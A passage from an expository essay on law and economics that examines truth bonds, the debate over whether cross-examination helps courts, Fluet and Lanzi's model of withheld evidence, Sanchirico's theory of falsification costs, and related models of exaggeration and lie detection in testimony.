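If a truth-revealing mechanism works perfectly, nobody lies, and everyone who pays a sanction is honest. In the example, ten of every 100 mothers who are certain that the rich man is the father are wrong, and each of those ten loses 33.

Cooter and Emons reply that the expected sanction never exceeds what the witness gains by testifying. An honest mother who is certain about the rich man still gains a net 13.7 on average. Neutral witnesses like the pedestrian gain nothing from testifying, so the right sanction for their mistakes is zero. On this view, the fear of scaring witnesses away is a good reason to spare neutral ones, but a poor reason to spare people who profit from what they say.

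The reply is weaker for people who dislike risk. If the mother who is certain about the rich man tells the truth, she gains 17 nine times out of ten and loses 16 the tenth time. If she pretends to be unsure, she always gains either 7 or 4. A cautious person might well pretend, and the court would again hear feigned doubt. The judge must also know who is neutral. If the pedestrian is an old friend of one of the drivers, the zero sanction lets her lie without punishment.

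The law already attaches consequences to inaccuracy in a few places. Under two of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct for lawyers, testimony can count as false even if the witness was only mistaken, since innocent misstatements can also affect a court's decision, according to *Lawyers' Duty of Candor and the Problem of False Testimony*. However, those rules bind lawyers and do not penalize the mistaken witness. A German statute comes closer to doing so in antitrust cases, where Cooter and Emons report that an expert who gives misleading testimony for one side can be liable even if nobody proves that he lied.

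### Witnesses who cannot afford a bond

The poor young man in the paternity suit may be as truthful as the rich old one but have no money to stake on his testimony. Cooter and Emons compare truth bonds with bail. Most Americans who post bail borrow the money from a bail bondsman, and professional lenders might similarly assess a witness's credibility and put up his bond. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published a similar proposal for political advertising. A candidate with little money could have a fact checker approve a message in advance, and a bond market would then underwrite the candidate's pledge that it was honest.

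A lender could safely lend to that candidate because someone had already checked the message. Nobody can check in advance whether the employee saw his boss, which is why the court needs his testimony. The lender would have to judge his credibility much as a jury does, and would charge an honest witness more if his story seemed implausible. Borrowing can also weaken the incentive to tell the truth. If the witness forfeits a bond and cannot repay the loan, the lender bears the loss, and the witness has risked only his fee.

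A rich litigant could cause the same trouble by promising to cover whatever his witness forfeits. Cooter and Emons suggest treating such a promise as suborning perjury, the crime of getting someone else to lie under oath.

### Opinions that nobody can contradict

An economist might testify that a company has no more than 20% of its market. If someone produces figures that point to 40%, the economist can say he defined the market differently. Bonds on news reports would run into the same problem. The blog post *News Accuracy Bonds* notes that some mistakes are too abstract or subtle to prove to a judge.

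Cooter and Emons propose that the cross-examiner instead ask the economist whether at least half of the industrial economists at major universities would agree with him, given the same evidence. If he hesitates, she could ask about 30%, and then ask what percentage he would bet money on. An expert with eccentric views would have to admit that they are eccentric, although he could still argue that he is right.

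The court would learn how many economists agree with the witness, which is useful against experts who present a fringe theory as settled science, but it would not learn whether the majority is right. Someone would also have to survey economists who had studied the evidence in the case, which could be expensive.

Witnesses can also avoid contradiction by saying very little. In the model, even an unsure witness has to name one of the men, but a real witness can say that she has no idea, leaving nothing for later evidence to contradict. Cooter and Emons concede that their mechanism does not stop people from withholding facts that the other side fails to ask about. They suggest that a witness could also post a bond on the claim that she has left out nothing relevant.

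### Waiting for later evidence

In the paternity example, later evidence always either confirms or contradicts the testimony. If it did so in only one case in ten, the sanctions of 33, 18 and 3 would have to rise tenfold, to 330, 180 and 30. Few witnesses could post such bonds, and the rare honest witness whom the evidence contradicted would lose a large sum. The proposal therefore suits disputes in which a good test is likely to follow, as DNA testing now does in most paternity suits. It is less suited to disputes about an unrecorded conversation between two people.

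Later evidence may also depend on the bonds themselves. If one witness's testimony can cost another his bond, it is usually better to testify last. A judge may also hesitate to find a fact if the finding will cost someone a large sum. Cooter and Emons raise both problems, and they also worry about using the court's own verdict as the test of accuracy. They compare this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which each judge wins a prize for picking the winner and so votes for whoever the others seem likely to choose. Suppose a night porter saw the boss at the cartel meeting but knows that a bishop will swear that the boss was elsewhere. If the porter forfeits his bond whenever the court believes the bishop, it would be safer for him to agree with the bishop. Cooter and Emons suggest that the ordinary civil standard, under which the more likely account wins, may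 be wrong for deciding who forfeits a bond, but they leave open what should replace it.

Money could encourage people to look for evidence. The opposing side already has a reason to search, because it collects the bond. *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) proposes a scheme for the media and public debate in which a speaker pledges money behind a statement, and anyone who proves the statement false to a panel of private arbitrators can claim the money. In a trial, a larger reward would probably turn up more evidence. The right bond would then be harder to calculate, because the chance of contradiction would depend on the bond's size.

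Miller (2001), in *Perjury and information weighting*, proposes a smaller reform that keeps the crime of perjury. Miller considers a defendant on trial for perjury who may have lied in an earlier civil trial. Some of the evidence was available when the defendant testified, and some surfaced only after the civil trial ended. Miller argues that perjury rules should give more weight to the later evidence, which would reduce the defendant's incentive to lie and, to a lesser extent, make perjury verdicts more accurate.

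One possible explanation is that a liar can fit his story to the evidence he knows about. If the boss knows the plaintiff has his hotel bill, he will admit to being in town and deny only that he went to the meeting. He cannot fit his story to a diary that nobody has found yet. An honest defendant has less to fear from the diary, since it will probably support him. But unlike a truth bond, Miller's rule can affect only cases that a prosecutor decides to bring.

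## The dispute over whether cross-examination helps a court find the truth

Perjury charges and truth bonds often depend on evidence that turns up long after the verdict. The factfinder has to decide before then, and cross-examination is the main test of a witness in a common-law trial. Lawyers have argued for well over a century about whether it helps a court find the truth.

In the 1940 edition of his treatise on evidence, Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Stryker's *Cross-Examination* (1952) reprints the surrounding passage, which is less confident than that line. Wigmore concedes that lawyers often abuse cross-examination, and says it may in some ways fill the place that torture had in medieval European courts. He adds that a skilful lawyer can "make the truth appear like falsehood". He thought "proper control" could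 remedy this, but does not explain in the passage what that control should be. His main evidence for the power of cross-examination is that experienced lawyers have hardly ever doubted it.

John Langbein, an American legal historian, replied in a footnote to a 1985 article that Wigmore's praise was "nothing more than an article of faith". In the article, Langbein urged American civil courts to become more like German ones. Bryan (2003) explains in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure* that a German judge decides the order of the evidence, questions the witnesses and dictates a summary of their testimony, and that the court appoints the experts. Langbein thought this left lawyers fewer chances to obstruct the search for truth by tactical manoeuvring. The debate that followed was mostly about whether Americans could import such a system. Critics called the idea culturally naive and politically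 impossible. They may be right, but their objections don't show whether German judges get the facts right more often.

Frankel (1975), then a federal trial judge in New York, objected to cross-examiners' motives in *The Search for Truth*. He accepted that their techniques expose dishonest witnesses, but called the techniques "equally lethal for heroes and villains". He argued that a lawyer's job is to win without breaking the law, and that at any given time a good many lawyers can win only if the truth does not come out. He also pointed out that historians and doctors look for facts without appointing two partisans to argue over them. Frankel admitted that his general claims rested on observation and conversations with other judges. Wigmore had also relied on professional experience, but drew the opposite conclusion.

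Stryker, a practising lawyer who admired Wigmore, inadvertently supports Frankel. He first declares that truth is the only legitimate object of a trial, then writes three pages later that persuasion is or should be the lawyer's sole object in the courtroom. However, he warns young lawyers that jurors sympathise with witnesses and may find against a client whose lawyer attacks one they believe to be honest. This gives lawyers a reason not to abuse witnesses who seem honest, but it does not protect an honest witness who looks shifty.

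Witnesses can be wrong without lying. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* (2024) contrasts two cross-examinations from films. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the lawyer reveals the bias of a witness who is testifying in bad faith. In *My Cousin Vinny*, the lawyer leads a witness to realise that he spent twenty minutes cooking grits, so he may have seen the defendants and heard the shots at two different times. That mistake came to light because the witness remembered something that conflicted with his story. A witness who sincerely picks the wrong man out of a line-up may have no such memory. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, criticises the U.S. Supreme Court for trusting cross-examination to deal with unreliable identifications, given how many convictions have rested on mistaken ones. Epstein also draws on Langbein's history of English criminal trials, in which cross-examination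 by defence lawyers developed in response to fraudulent evidence and corrupt witnesses. It may therefore do little to expose honest mistakes.

Questioning by judges has its own weaknesses. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), Damaska notes that a continental European judge has to read the file before she can question anyone, so she starts with a theory of the case and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. A hostile questioner may also be better than a judge at exposing a faulty memory. But when the parties control the evidence, their lawyers rehearse witnesses, and a witness may come to remember what the lawyer hoped to hear. Damaska concluded that speculation could not settle which method is more accurate.

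Damaska also explained why a well-known experiment had not settled the dispute. Student judges heard 50 factual statements about a tavern brawl, half of them favourable to a man who claimed self-defence. Either one speaker read out all 50, or two opposing speakers read out 25 each. Among students whom the researchers had led to expect guilt, those who heard two speakers convicted less often than those who heard one. But nobody questioned a witness, and the students apparently took every statement as true. The researchers also had no correct verdict to compare with the students' verdicts, so Damaska observed that the students who resisted their bias might have been the ones who were wrong.

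### A model of withheld evidence

Fluet and Lanzi make the dispute more precise by comparing a court's accuracy under three procedures: no examination, cross-examination alone, and cross-examination followed by redirect. Their model covers withheld evidence, not outright lies, so it does not directly describe the employee in the cartel case. It more closely describes a plaintiff who shows the court a helpful letter and withholds a damaging one.

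Two such letters can represent the evidence in their main numerical example. Half of the time, the plaintiff is in the right, but neither side knows at the start whether he is. The first letter always exists, and 70% of the time it favours the side that is in the right. Half of the time there is also a second letter, which proves which side is in the right. The judge does not know whether it exists.

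The case then proceeds in five steps:

1. Each side decides how hard to search. A search either finds all the letters there are or finds nothing. A more thorough search is more likely to succeed, but its cost rises steeply.
2. Each side chooses what to show the judge. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so he loses if he shows nothing. If the first letter helps him and the second hurts him, he shows the first and hides the second. If the defendant has found the second letter too, the defendant produces it and wins.
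3. If the plaintiff has shown only a helpful first letter and the defendant has nothing to answer it with, the defendant's lawyer cross-examines the plaintiff. She picks the line of questioning that makes him most likely to fail, as long as a failure would still change the judge's decision. Harsher questioning catches more plaintiffs who are hiding a letter, but it also trips up more honest ones.
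4. If the procedure allows redirect, the plaintiff's lawyer tries to repair the damage.
5. The judge decides. She knows how reliable the questioning is and how hard each side is likely to have searched. If the two sides' cases seem equally likely, the defendant wins.

The questions in steps 3 and 4 can show only whether the plaintiff is hiding something, not who is in the right. De Benedetto and Peruzzi similarly treat cross-examination as a source of evidence about how far to trust other evidence, which philosophers call higher-order evidence.

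| Procedure | Plaintiff's search succeeds | Defendant's search succeeds | Wrong verdicts for plaintiff | Wrong verdicts for defendant | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | 9.6% | 13.6% | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 4.0% | 22.4% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 7.7% | 14.8% | 77.4% |

*The two columns of wrong verdicts follow from Fluet and Lanzi's formulas. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

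In this invented example, a judge who saw all the evidence herself would decide 85% of cases correctly. She would still be wrong when the first letter was misleading and there was no second. With no evidence, she would be right half the time. Cross-examination alone lowers accuracy by about three percentage points, and adding redirect raises it to slightly above the level with no examination. The size of these effects is not evidence about real courts, but the reasons behind them are more informative.

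### Why cross-examination alone does not help

Suppose both sides search as they do under cross-examination alone. In 1,000 cases where the plaintiff has shown a helpful first letter and the defendant has no answer to it, 172 plaintiffs are hiding a second letter, and all 172 are in the wrong. The other 828 are honest. The first letter is right 70% of the time, so about 580 of them are in the right. A judge who found for all 1,000 plaintiffs would be correct about 580 times.

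The cross-examiner would like every plaintiff to fail. But the judge knows how harsh the questioning is, and if almost everyone failed, she would ignore it. A failure has to bring her estimate that the plaintiff is in the right down to 50%, at which point the tie goes to the defendant. For that to happen, the plaintiffs who fail must include as many who are in the wrong as in the right. In terms of the true-positive rate β and the false-positive rate α, this means

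0.7 × 828α = 0.3 × 828α + 172β,

which gives β/α ≈ 1.9. The harshest questioning that meets this condition trips up 84.9% of the deceitful plaintiffs and 44.0% of the honest ones.

As a result, 146 deceitful and 364 honest plaintiffs fail. Half of these 510 are in the right, so when the judge finds against them all, she is correct 255 times, exactly as often as if she had found for them. Of the 490 who pass, about 325 are in the right, so she decides 580 cases correctly in total, the same number as before. Cross-examination has reversed 510 verdicts without making them more accurate overall. It has helped defendants, because the cross-examiner keeps making her questions harsher until a plaintiff who fails is as likely to be in the right as in the wrong.

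### Why both sides search less

Cross-examination harms accuracy only by discouraging the defendant from searching for evidence. A defendant benefits from searching only if the plaintiff is hiding a letter, and cross-examination would defeat 85% of those plaintiffs anyway. A search that was sure to succeed would raise the defendant's chance of winning by 6.4 percentage points without cross-examination but only 0.9 points with it, so the defendant searches much less when cross-examination is available.

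That makes the defendant's silence less informative. If the defendant has searched hard and still has nothing to say, there is probably no damaging letter to find, but silence after little searching is weak evidence of that. In the example, the chance that the plaintiff is hiding something when the defendant stays silent rises from 13% to 17%.

The plaintiff also has less reason to search. If he finds the evidence, cross-examination lowers his chance of winning from 54% to 40%. Most of the drop comes from cases in which he has hidden nothing but might fail anyway. The defendant's reduced effort alone would lower the judge's accuracy from 76.8% to 75.5%, and the plaintiff's lowers it further, to 73.7%.

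*Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) uses an earlier version of the model to separate these effects in a medical malpractice case. A patient has suffered a complication, and the judge must decide whether poor care was the likely cause. Half of such patients have old medical records that show whether they had a condition that could explain the complication. A patient whose record shows the condition hides the record, and the defendant finds it 70% of the time. The judge's error rate is about 21%.

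The defendant's lawyer may then cross-examine. At first she asks questions that expose every patient who is hiding a record but wrongly trip up 26% of those who have none. The error rate stays at about 21%. Because these questions catch every patient who hides a record, the defendant stops searching for one. The judge then trusts patients without records less, so the lawyer can switch to harsher questions that trip up 92% of the honest ones. Before, the judge would have ignored a failure on such questions. The error rate rises to 33%, and the patient's chance of winning falls to 37%, compared with 88% without cross-examination.

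In their later paper, Fluet and Lanzi agree with Posner that the threat of cross-examination leads to fewer misleading reports, but find that decisions can still get worse. The plaintiff in their model has little reason to be deterred, because he loses if he presents no evidence and nobody punishes him for hiding a letter. He may as well present his case and risk being questioned.

Less searching saves money. In the main example, the two sides together spend 9.8% of the amount at stake on searching if there is no examination, 6.4% with cross-examination alone and 8.8% when redirect is added. A society that cared enough about the cost of trials might accept some loss of accuracy for these savings, although the model leaves out what lawyers charge for preparing their questions.

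### What redirect changes

A plaintiff's possible answers under questioning range from reassuring to incriminating. A cross-examiner who knows that nobody will question the plaintiff after her can ask a question that groups the mildly suspicious answers with the damning ones. The judge learns only that the plaintiff failed, so the mildly suspicious answers look worse than they are. On redirect, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask a question that separates the two groups, and the judge goes back to believing plaintiffs whose answers were only mildly suspicious.

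A cross-examiner who expects this has to choose questions that will survive redirect. Each kind of answer that counts as a failure must be incriminating enough by itself to justify finding against the plaintiff. In the example, it must be at least 2.3 times as likely to come from a deceitful plaintiff as from an honest one. Without redirect, failures need only be 1.9 times as likely among deceitful plaintiffs on average. The threshold is higher with redirect because the defendant searches more, so fewer unanswered plaintiffs are hiding anything.

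Redirect lowers the false-positive rate from 44.0% to 4.8% and the true-positive rate from 84.9% to 54.5%. Out of 1,000 unanswered plaintiffs, 150 are now hiding a letter. About 82 of them fail, along with 41 honest plaintiffs. The judge decides 660 of these cases correctly, compared with 595 if she believed everyone. Nearly half of the deceitful plaintiffs escape detection, but redirect clears so many honest ones that the judge does better overall.

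Fluet and Lanzi find that this outcome is the same as if a neutral judge had asked the questions. In their model, Langbein's judge and Wigmore's lawyers do equally well, as long as both sides' lawyers get a turn. This assumes that the judge could ask the same questions as the lawyers and learn as much from the answers. Damaska's worry about judges who have already formed a theory is one reason to doubt this assumption. Stryker quotes another reason from James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and historian of criminal law, who compared cross-examining through a French judge to fighting by telling a proxy where to strike.

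Redirect does not always make examination worthwhile. Fluet and Lanzi repeat the example with a second set of possible tests. By one common measure, the two sets are equally good at telling deceitful plaintiffs from honest ones. With either set, a randomly chosen deceitful plaintiff would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 83% of the time. But the second set is better at clearing honest plaintiffs than at incriminating deceitful ones. A test that trips up only 1% of honest plaintiffs can catch 40% of deceitful ones in the first set, but only 5% in the second.

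With the second set, accuracy is 71.7% under cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect, so the court would do best with no examination. Questioning still helps the judge use the evidence she receives. Her accuracy would be 77.0% if the plaintiff searched as hard as he would without questioning. But honest plaintiffs fail 18.8% of the time even with redirect, and the reduced searching lowers accuracy more than the questioning raises it.

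### What it means to fail or pass

To interpret a plaintiff's failure, a judge needs to know how much more often deceitful plaintiffs fail than honest ones. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and for a failure it is β/α. Under cross-examination alone, with the first set of tests, it is 0.849/0.440, or about 1.9. For a pass, the ratio is (1 − α)/(1 − β), which is 0.560/0.151, so an honest plaintiff is about 3.7 times as likely to pass as a deceitful one.

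To find the chance that a particular plaintiff is hiding something, the judge multiplies her starting odds by the ratio. In the example, 172 of every 1,000 unanswered plaintiffs are hiding a letter, so the starting odds are about 1 to 4.8. A failure raises them to 1 to 2.5, a 29% chance. A pass lowers the chance to 5%. The table gives the results for both sets of tests.

| | First set, cross only | First set, with redirect | Second set, cross only | Second set, with redirect |
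|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plaintiffs who fail (α) | 44.0% | 4.8% | 64.6% | 18.8% |
| Deceitful plaintiffs who fail (β) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 99.4% | 64.9% |
| How many times likelier a deceitful plaintiff is to fail | 1.9 | 11 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| How many times likelier an honest plaintiff is to pass | 3.7 | 2.1 | about 60 | 2.3 |
| Chance of concealment before questioning | 17% | 15% | 21% | 16% |
| Chance of concealment after a failure | 29% | 67% | 29% | 39% |
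| Chance of concealment after a pass | 5% | 8% | under 1% | 7% |

Under cross-examination alone, about 71% of the plaintiffs who fail are honest, whichever set of tests the cross-examiner has. The first letter is right 70% of the time, so the judge's estimate of the chance that a failing plaintiff is in the right falls to 50% when five-sevenths of those who fail are honest, and the cross-examiner always brings it down to that level. With better tests, she would make more plaintiffs fail, but the same share of them would be honest. The judge is justified in finding against a plaintiff who fails, because he has not shown that he is more likely than not to be in the right, but the judge would be wrong to conclude that he was probably hiding something.

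Redirect makes failing a test much stronger evidence of concealment. In the first set of tests, a plaintiff who fails even though his own lawyer had a chance to help him is probably hiding something. Redirect also makes passing weaker evidence of honesty, because more deceitful plaintiffs pass. The contrast is greatest in the second set, where a plaintiff who survives harsh questioning without any help is almost certainly honest, though only about a third of honest plaintiffs survive it.

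In the model, deceitful plaintiffs always fail more often than honest ones, so Frankel's remark about heroes and villains is not literally true there. If it were, both ratios would be 1 and a sensible judge would ignore cross-examination. Still, a ratio of 1.9 is close enough to 1 that his complaint has some merit.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Under the model's assumptions, Fluet and Lanzi prove that cross-examination alone always makes decisions less accurate than no examination, and that once the plaintiff has found evidence, redirect always makes it more useful to the judge. Whether cross-examination and redirect together are better than no examination depends on the figures used, as the two sets of tests show.

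In the main version of the model, a lawyer who knows that the plaintiff has hidden nothing still tries to make him look deceitful, which would be unethical and possibly illegal. Fluet and Lanzi find that the conclusions of both proofs also hold if such a lawyer declines to cross-examine, or if the defendant knows the truth from the start, as a driver might know whether he was careless.

The harm from cross-examination alone depends on evidence taking effort to find. A pedestrian who happened to see a car crash did not search for anything, so the prospect of cross-examination does not change what she saw. If neither side's search mattered, cross-examination alone would leave accuracy unchanged, and adding redirect would improve it. The model's finding of harm therefore applies more to cases that depend on documents and expert studies than to a dispute between two eyewitnesses, though even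 there someone has to find the witnesses and persuade them to come forward.

The model also assumes a very capable judge, who knows how often honest plaintiffs fail each line of questioning. Only this knowledge stops the cross-examiner from tripping up nearly everyone. If a jury took every stumble as a sign of deceit, the cross-examiner would have no reason to hold back. Honest plaintiffs would then do worse than in the example, and accuracy could fall even if both sides searched as hard as ever. Real lawyers are also less capable than the model's, since they cannot adjust their questions precisely enough for a failure to leave the judge at exactly 50%. A lawyer whose questions leave the judge below 50% after a failure gives her better evidence than the model predicts.

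The model's most important assumption for perjury is that the plaintiff answers every question truthfully. He hides a letter, but under questioning he cannot invent a reason why it does not exist. Redirect works so well partly because his lawyer can only bring out more of the truth. The employee in the cartel case could use redirect to add a second lie, but whether that would help him depends on how hard it is to make up a new detail that fits everything he has already said.

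## The view that courts need only make lying harder than telling the truth

Suppose the employee explains on redirect that he and his boss shared the taxi a week earlier, on their way to a trade fair. If the judge allows the plaintiff's lawyer more questions, she can ask who paid, where they had lunch and how they got home. He only has to remember the answers if the trip happened, but if it didn't, he has to make up answers that agree with each other, with his earlier testimony and with any receipts the other side has.

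Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*, argues that trials depend on lying being harder than telling the truth. Legal scholars usually treat the limits of memory and attention as a problem for courts, because they lead honest witnesses into mistakes. Sanchirico, an American law professor, thinks these limits do courts more good than harm, because they make lying difficult. On this view, the key factor is the falsification cost, meaning the effort, expense and risk of error in constructing a false account. If lying is hard enough compared with telling the truth, many people will choose honesty, and courts can work without identifying every liar.

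### What a test of honesty needs

Sanchirico compares a court to a buyer who cannot tell gold from lead by looking and so heats the metal to see how it reacts. Such a test works only if gold and lead react differently and it is hard to make lead react like gold.

In one kind of medieval ordeal, the accused carried a hot iron, and the court acquitted him if his burns had not festered three days later. The result was hard to fake, but it depended on how well he healed rather than on whether he was guilty. Looking the questioner in the eye has the opposite weakness, since a liar who knows that people watch for it can easily do it. Sanchirico also objects to relying on perjury law, as he says Cooter and Emons do, because a prison sentence deters lying only if a court can already tell who lied. This objection is a little unfair to truth bonds, which rely on later evidence to show who lied.

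He prefers to look at how detailed and consistent the testimony is. Every detail gives the other side another chance to contradict the witness, but a witness who leaves out what he ought to remember looks evasive. When Bill Gates claimed ignorance under questioning in the U.S. government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the government's lawyer, David Boies, was pleased and wanted as many such answers as he could get.

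### Why lying is more work

An honest witness's details usually fit together because the events happened, but a liar has to check that his details fit together and match evidence he may not know about. He also has to prepare for questions. Suppose each answer can lead to three possible follow-up questions, and each question has three possible answers. Sanchirico calculates that three rounds of questioning could then unfold in 729 ways, with 273 different possible questions. Even the best chess players look only several moves ahead, and most witnesses have practiced lying much less than those players have practiced chess.

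Sooner or later the cross-examiner will ask something the liar has not prepared for. He must then invent an answer, check it against everything he has said so far, and remember it in case she returns to the subject. This is hard because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and only for several seconds. A student who has revised half the course may be lucky in a written exam, where the questions are fixed, but a cross-examiner chooses her questions as she goes and can move on to another topic if the witness knows one well.

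Liars who support each other's stories face a further difficulty if the judge keeps each of them out of the courtroom while the others testify. Suppose the employee and a colleague agree to say that they had dinner with the boss on the night of the meeting. The lawyer asks each of them the same four unexpected questions, such as who arrived last, and each question has three equally plausible answers. If they guess independently, they will agree on all four only one time in 81. Two honest witnesses who agree on each detail 80% of the time will agree on all four 41% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore strong evidence of honesty, but a single disagreement is weak evidence of lying, because 59% of honest pairs would also disagree on at least one answer.

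Other rules make lying harder too. Witnesses normally have to testify from memory. If they use notes to jog it, the other side can inspect the notes and ask about them. Sanchirico thinks this also explains the rule against leading questions in direct examination, because recalling a rehearsed story is harder for a liar than agreeing when his lawyer recites it.

Long questioning may make lying even harder relative to telling the truth, because tiredness affects recalling old memories less than keeping track of new inventions. In a deposition, which is sworn questioning before the trial, the lawyers can take turns while the witness carries on alone. Since 2000, federal rules have normally limited a deposition to one day of seven hours. Sanchirico acknowledges that this limit saves money and is kinder to witnesses, but points out that it also helps liars.

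### Coaching and document review

A lawyer can do much of a liar's work for him. She can predict the questions, point out contradictions and rehearse the answers with him until he knows them. If he reads the documents the other side has, he also learns which facts his story must avoid.

But preparation also helps honest witnesses. An old diary may remind the employee of something he had forgotten, and practice may help him explain it clearly. Sanchirico argues that courts should ask whether coaching saves more effort for liars or for honest witnesses. Suppose that without coaching, a liar would need 100 hours to prepare convincing testimony and an honest witness would need 10. If coaching reduced these figures to 40 and 5, it would help both but shrink the difference from 90 hours to 35.

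An American federal judge can order a side to hand over documents that a witness used to prepare, if justice requires it. In *Julian v. Raytheon*, a court ordered one side to disclose a binder that its lawyer had put together for its witnesses, although such work is usually confidential. The cross-examiner can still keep her planned questions secret. Disclosure threatens liars most, since their notes might show earlier versions of the story.

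The rule does not cover conversations. Sanchirico thinks this is reasonable, because a conversation is often enough to revive a real memory but is a poor way to construct and memorise a complicated lie. He offers no measurements, so oral coaching may still help liars more than honest witnesses. Making lying harder also does nothing to deter a witness who has sincerely come to remember what his lawyer hoped to hear.

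### When the lie succeeds

Sanchirico thinks trials can deter lawbreaking even when some lies succeed, because preparing a liar takes time and money. He compares this expense to a tax on breaking the law. Suppose joining the cartel would earn the boss $50,000, and defending a lawsuit would cost him $10,000 if he is innocent but $70,000 if he has to prepare false witnesses. Joining would add $60,000 to his legal costs, so a boss who expects a lawsuit either way should stay out, even if he is certain that his witnesses would fool the jury.

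This works less well if lawsuits are rare. If the boss has only a one-in-ten chance of being sued either way, joining the cartel adds an average of $6,000 to his legal costs, much less than the $50,000 he gains. When the lie succeeds, the cartel's victims get nothing. Sanchirico accepts that such verdicts are less accurate, but he considers accuracy less important than whether people obey the law in the first place.

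The boss's opponent can make lying harder by preparing a better cross-examination, which forces the boss to prepare more. Sanchirico expects this rivalry to stop either side from finding an easy way to win. It protects the court less if only one side can afford the preparation.

### How many sides to hear

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, treat the cost of lying as a waste that courts should limit. In their model, a judge sets the damages a defendant owes a plaintiff, and both sides know the right amount. Each side that testifies pays a fixed cost plus a cost for exaggerating, which quadruples when the exaggeration doubles.

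To put their numbers in dollars, suppose that exaggerating by $10,000 costs $5,000. If the judge hears only the plaintiff, every extra dollar he claims adds a dollar to the award. The first dollars of exaggeration cost almost nothing, but each further dollar costs more than the last. At $10,000, another dollar would cost a dollar, so he stops there. The judge expects this, subtracts $10,000 and awards the right amount. The plaintiff gains nothing overall from exaggerating, but an honest claim would leave him worse off, because the judge would subtract $10,000 from that as well.

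If the judge hears both sides, she averages their claims. An extra dollar of exaggeration moves the award by only 50 cents, so the plaintiff claims $5,000 too much and the defendant admits to $5,000 too little, and their exaggerations cancel out. Each side spends $1,250 on exaggerating. Together they spend $2,500, compared with $5,000 when the plaintiff testifies alone, but both sides now pay the fixed cost.

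| Whom the judge hears | Exaggeration by each side heard | Total cost if the fixed cost is $1,000 | Total cost if the fixed cost is $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side | $10,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Both sides | $5,000 | $4,500 | $10,500 |

The judge can also hear nobody and award her best guess. That saves the costs of testimony but leads to inaccurate awards. The harm from these inaccuracies depends on how uncertain she is at the start and how much society cares about accuracy. If *F* is the fixed cost for each side and *A* is the average harm from guessing, the best choice is as follows:

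- If *F* is at most $2,500, the judge should hear both sides when *A* is at least 2*F* + $2,500, and otherwise neither.
- If *F* is more than $2,500, she should hear one side when *A* is at least *F* + $5,000, and otherwise neither.

For example, if guessing would do $8,000 of harm, she should hear both sides when the fixed cost is $1,000 and neither when it is $4,000.

The judge can reduce exaggeration further by sometimes leaving the claims unread. Suppose guessing would do only $2,000 of harm, too little to justify hearing both sides in the usual way. If she promises to read their claims only 40% of the time, each side exaggerates by $2,000 instead of $5,000. The exaggeration then costs $400 in total, and the remaining inaccuracy costs $1,200. This is better than guessing every time if each side's fixed cost is below $200. However, a litigant who has paid to prepare a case may reasonably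 object if the judge decides it without reading what he submitted.

Hearing the sides one after the other may even eliminate exaggeration. If the defendant responds to an inflated claim by understating the damages, the plaintiff gains nothing by inflating the claim. But Emons and Fluet note that this is only one possible outcome, and both sides might exaggerate by $5,000 as before.

In these versions, the judge decides who testifies. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) lets the parties choose, and at most one side testifies. If the right amount is close to what the judge already expects, neither side testifies, because there is little to gain. If it is far away, only the side that benefits from the truth testifies, and it exaggerates. When exaggeration isn't too expensive, letting the parties choose works better if society cares moderately about accuracy,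 while letting the judge choose works better if society cares very little or a great deal. If spending on exaggeration is high and the fixed cost is low, letting the judge choose is always better, because she can require both sides to testify.

These models support the case for making lying costly, but only in part. If exaggeration became twice as expensive, a plaintiff testifying alone would exaggerate half as much and spend half as much on it. But costs that rise gradually never make him completely honest. When both sides testify, each wastes $1,250 regardless of who is in the right, so the spending does not punish wrongdoers in particular.

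### When one side can lie more cheaply

The judge can correct for exaggeration only because she knows exactly what it costs each side. Suppose a wealthy plaintiff has experts who will exaggerate for half the usual price. If he testifies alone, he will exaggerate by $20,000 and spend $10,000 on it, twice as much as an ordinary plaintiff. A judge who knows about the discount will subtract $20,000 and get the award right. If she takes him for an ordinary plaintiff, she will subtract only $10,000 and award him $10,000 too much.

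If the judge suspects that some plaintiffs have this advantage but can't tell which, she may subtract too little from wealthy plaintiffs' claims and too much from the others'. A plaintiff who refuses on principle to exaggerate does worst. Emons and Fluet expect this uncertainty to strengthen the case for hearing both sides, though they do not work this out. Hearing both would help less if only one side could afford the cheaper experts.

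### Asking for details that someone can check

In Emons and Fluet's models, every claim is a precise number, but a real witness can often avoid the work of inventing details by being vague. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, analyse the Verifiability Approach, an interviewing method that looks for details an investigator could check, such as the name of someone who was present. Such details make a lie more believable but also easier to disprove. According to the paper, people who use the method judge correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 54% for judgements based on facial expressions and other behaviour. Telling interviewees about the method makes it more accurate, because honest people then add more checkable details than liars do.

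In their model, a suspect gives a judge either a precise or a vague account. Inventing a precise account takes mental effort. The judge can decide immediately or spend resources to check the account first, and checks are more reliable if the account is precise. If a check contradicts the suspect and the judge convicts him, he receives an extra penalty for obstructing justice.

If inventing details took enough effort, guilty suspects would never do it, and the judge could believe every precise account. Ioannidis and colleagues think this is hard to achieve in practice, because people with a lot to hide will make a great effort. When inventing details takes less effort, suspects' statements help the judge only if a guilty suspect would rather be vague than face a check that is sure to happen. *Lie detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, leaves out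 the mental effort and finds that the extra penalty must then exceed (1 − *r*)/*r* times the harm of an ordinary conviction, where *r* is the chance that a check gives the right answer. If checks are right 80% of the time, the extra penalty must be more than a quarter as bad as the conviction.

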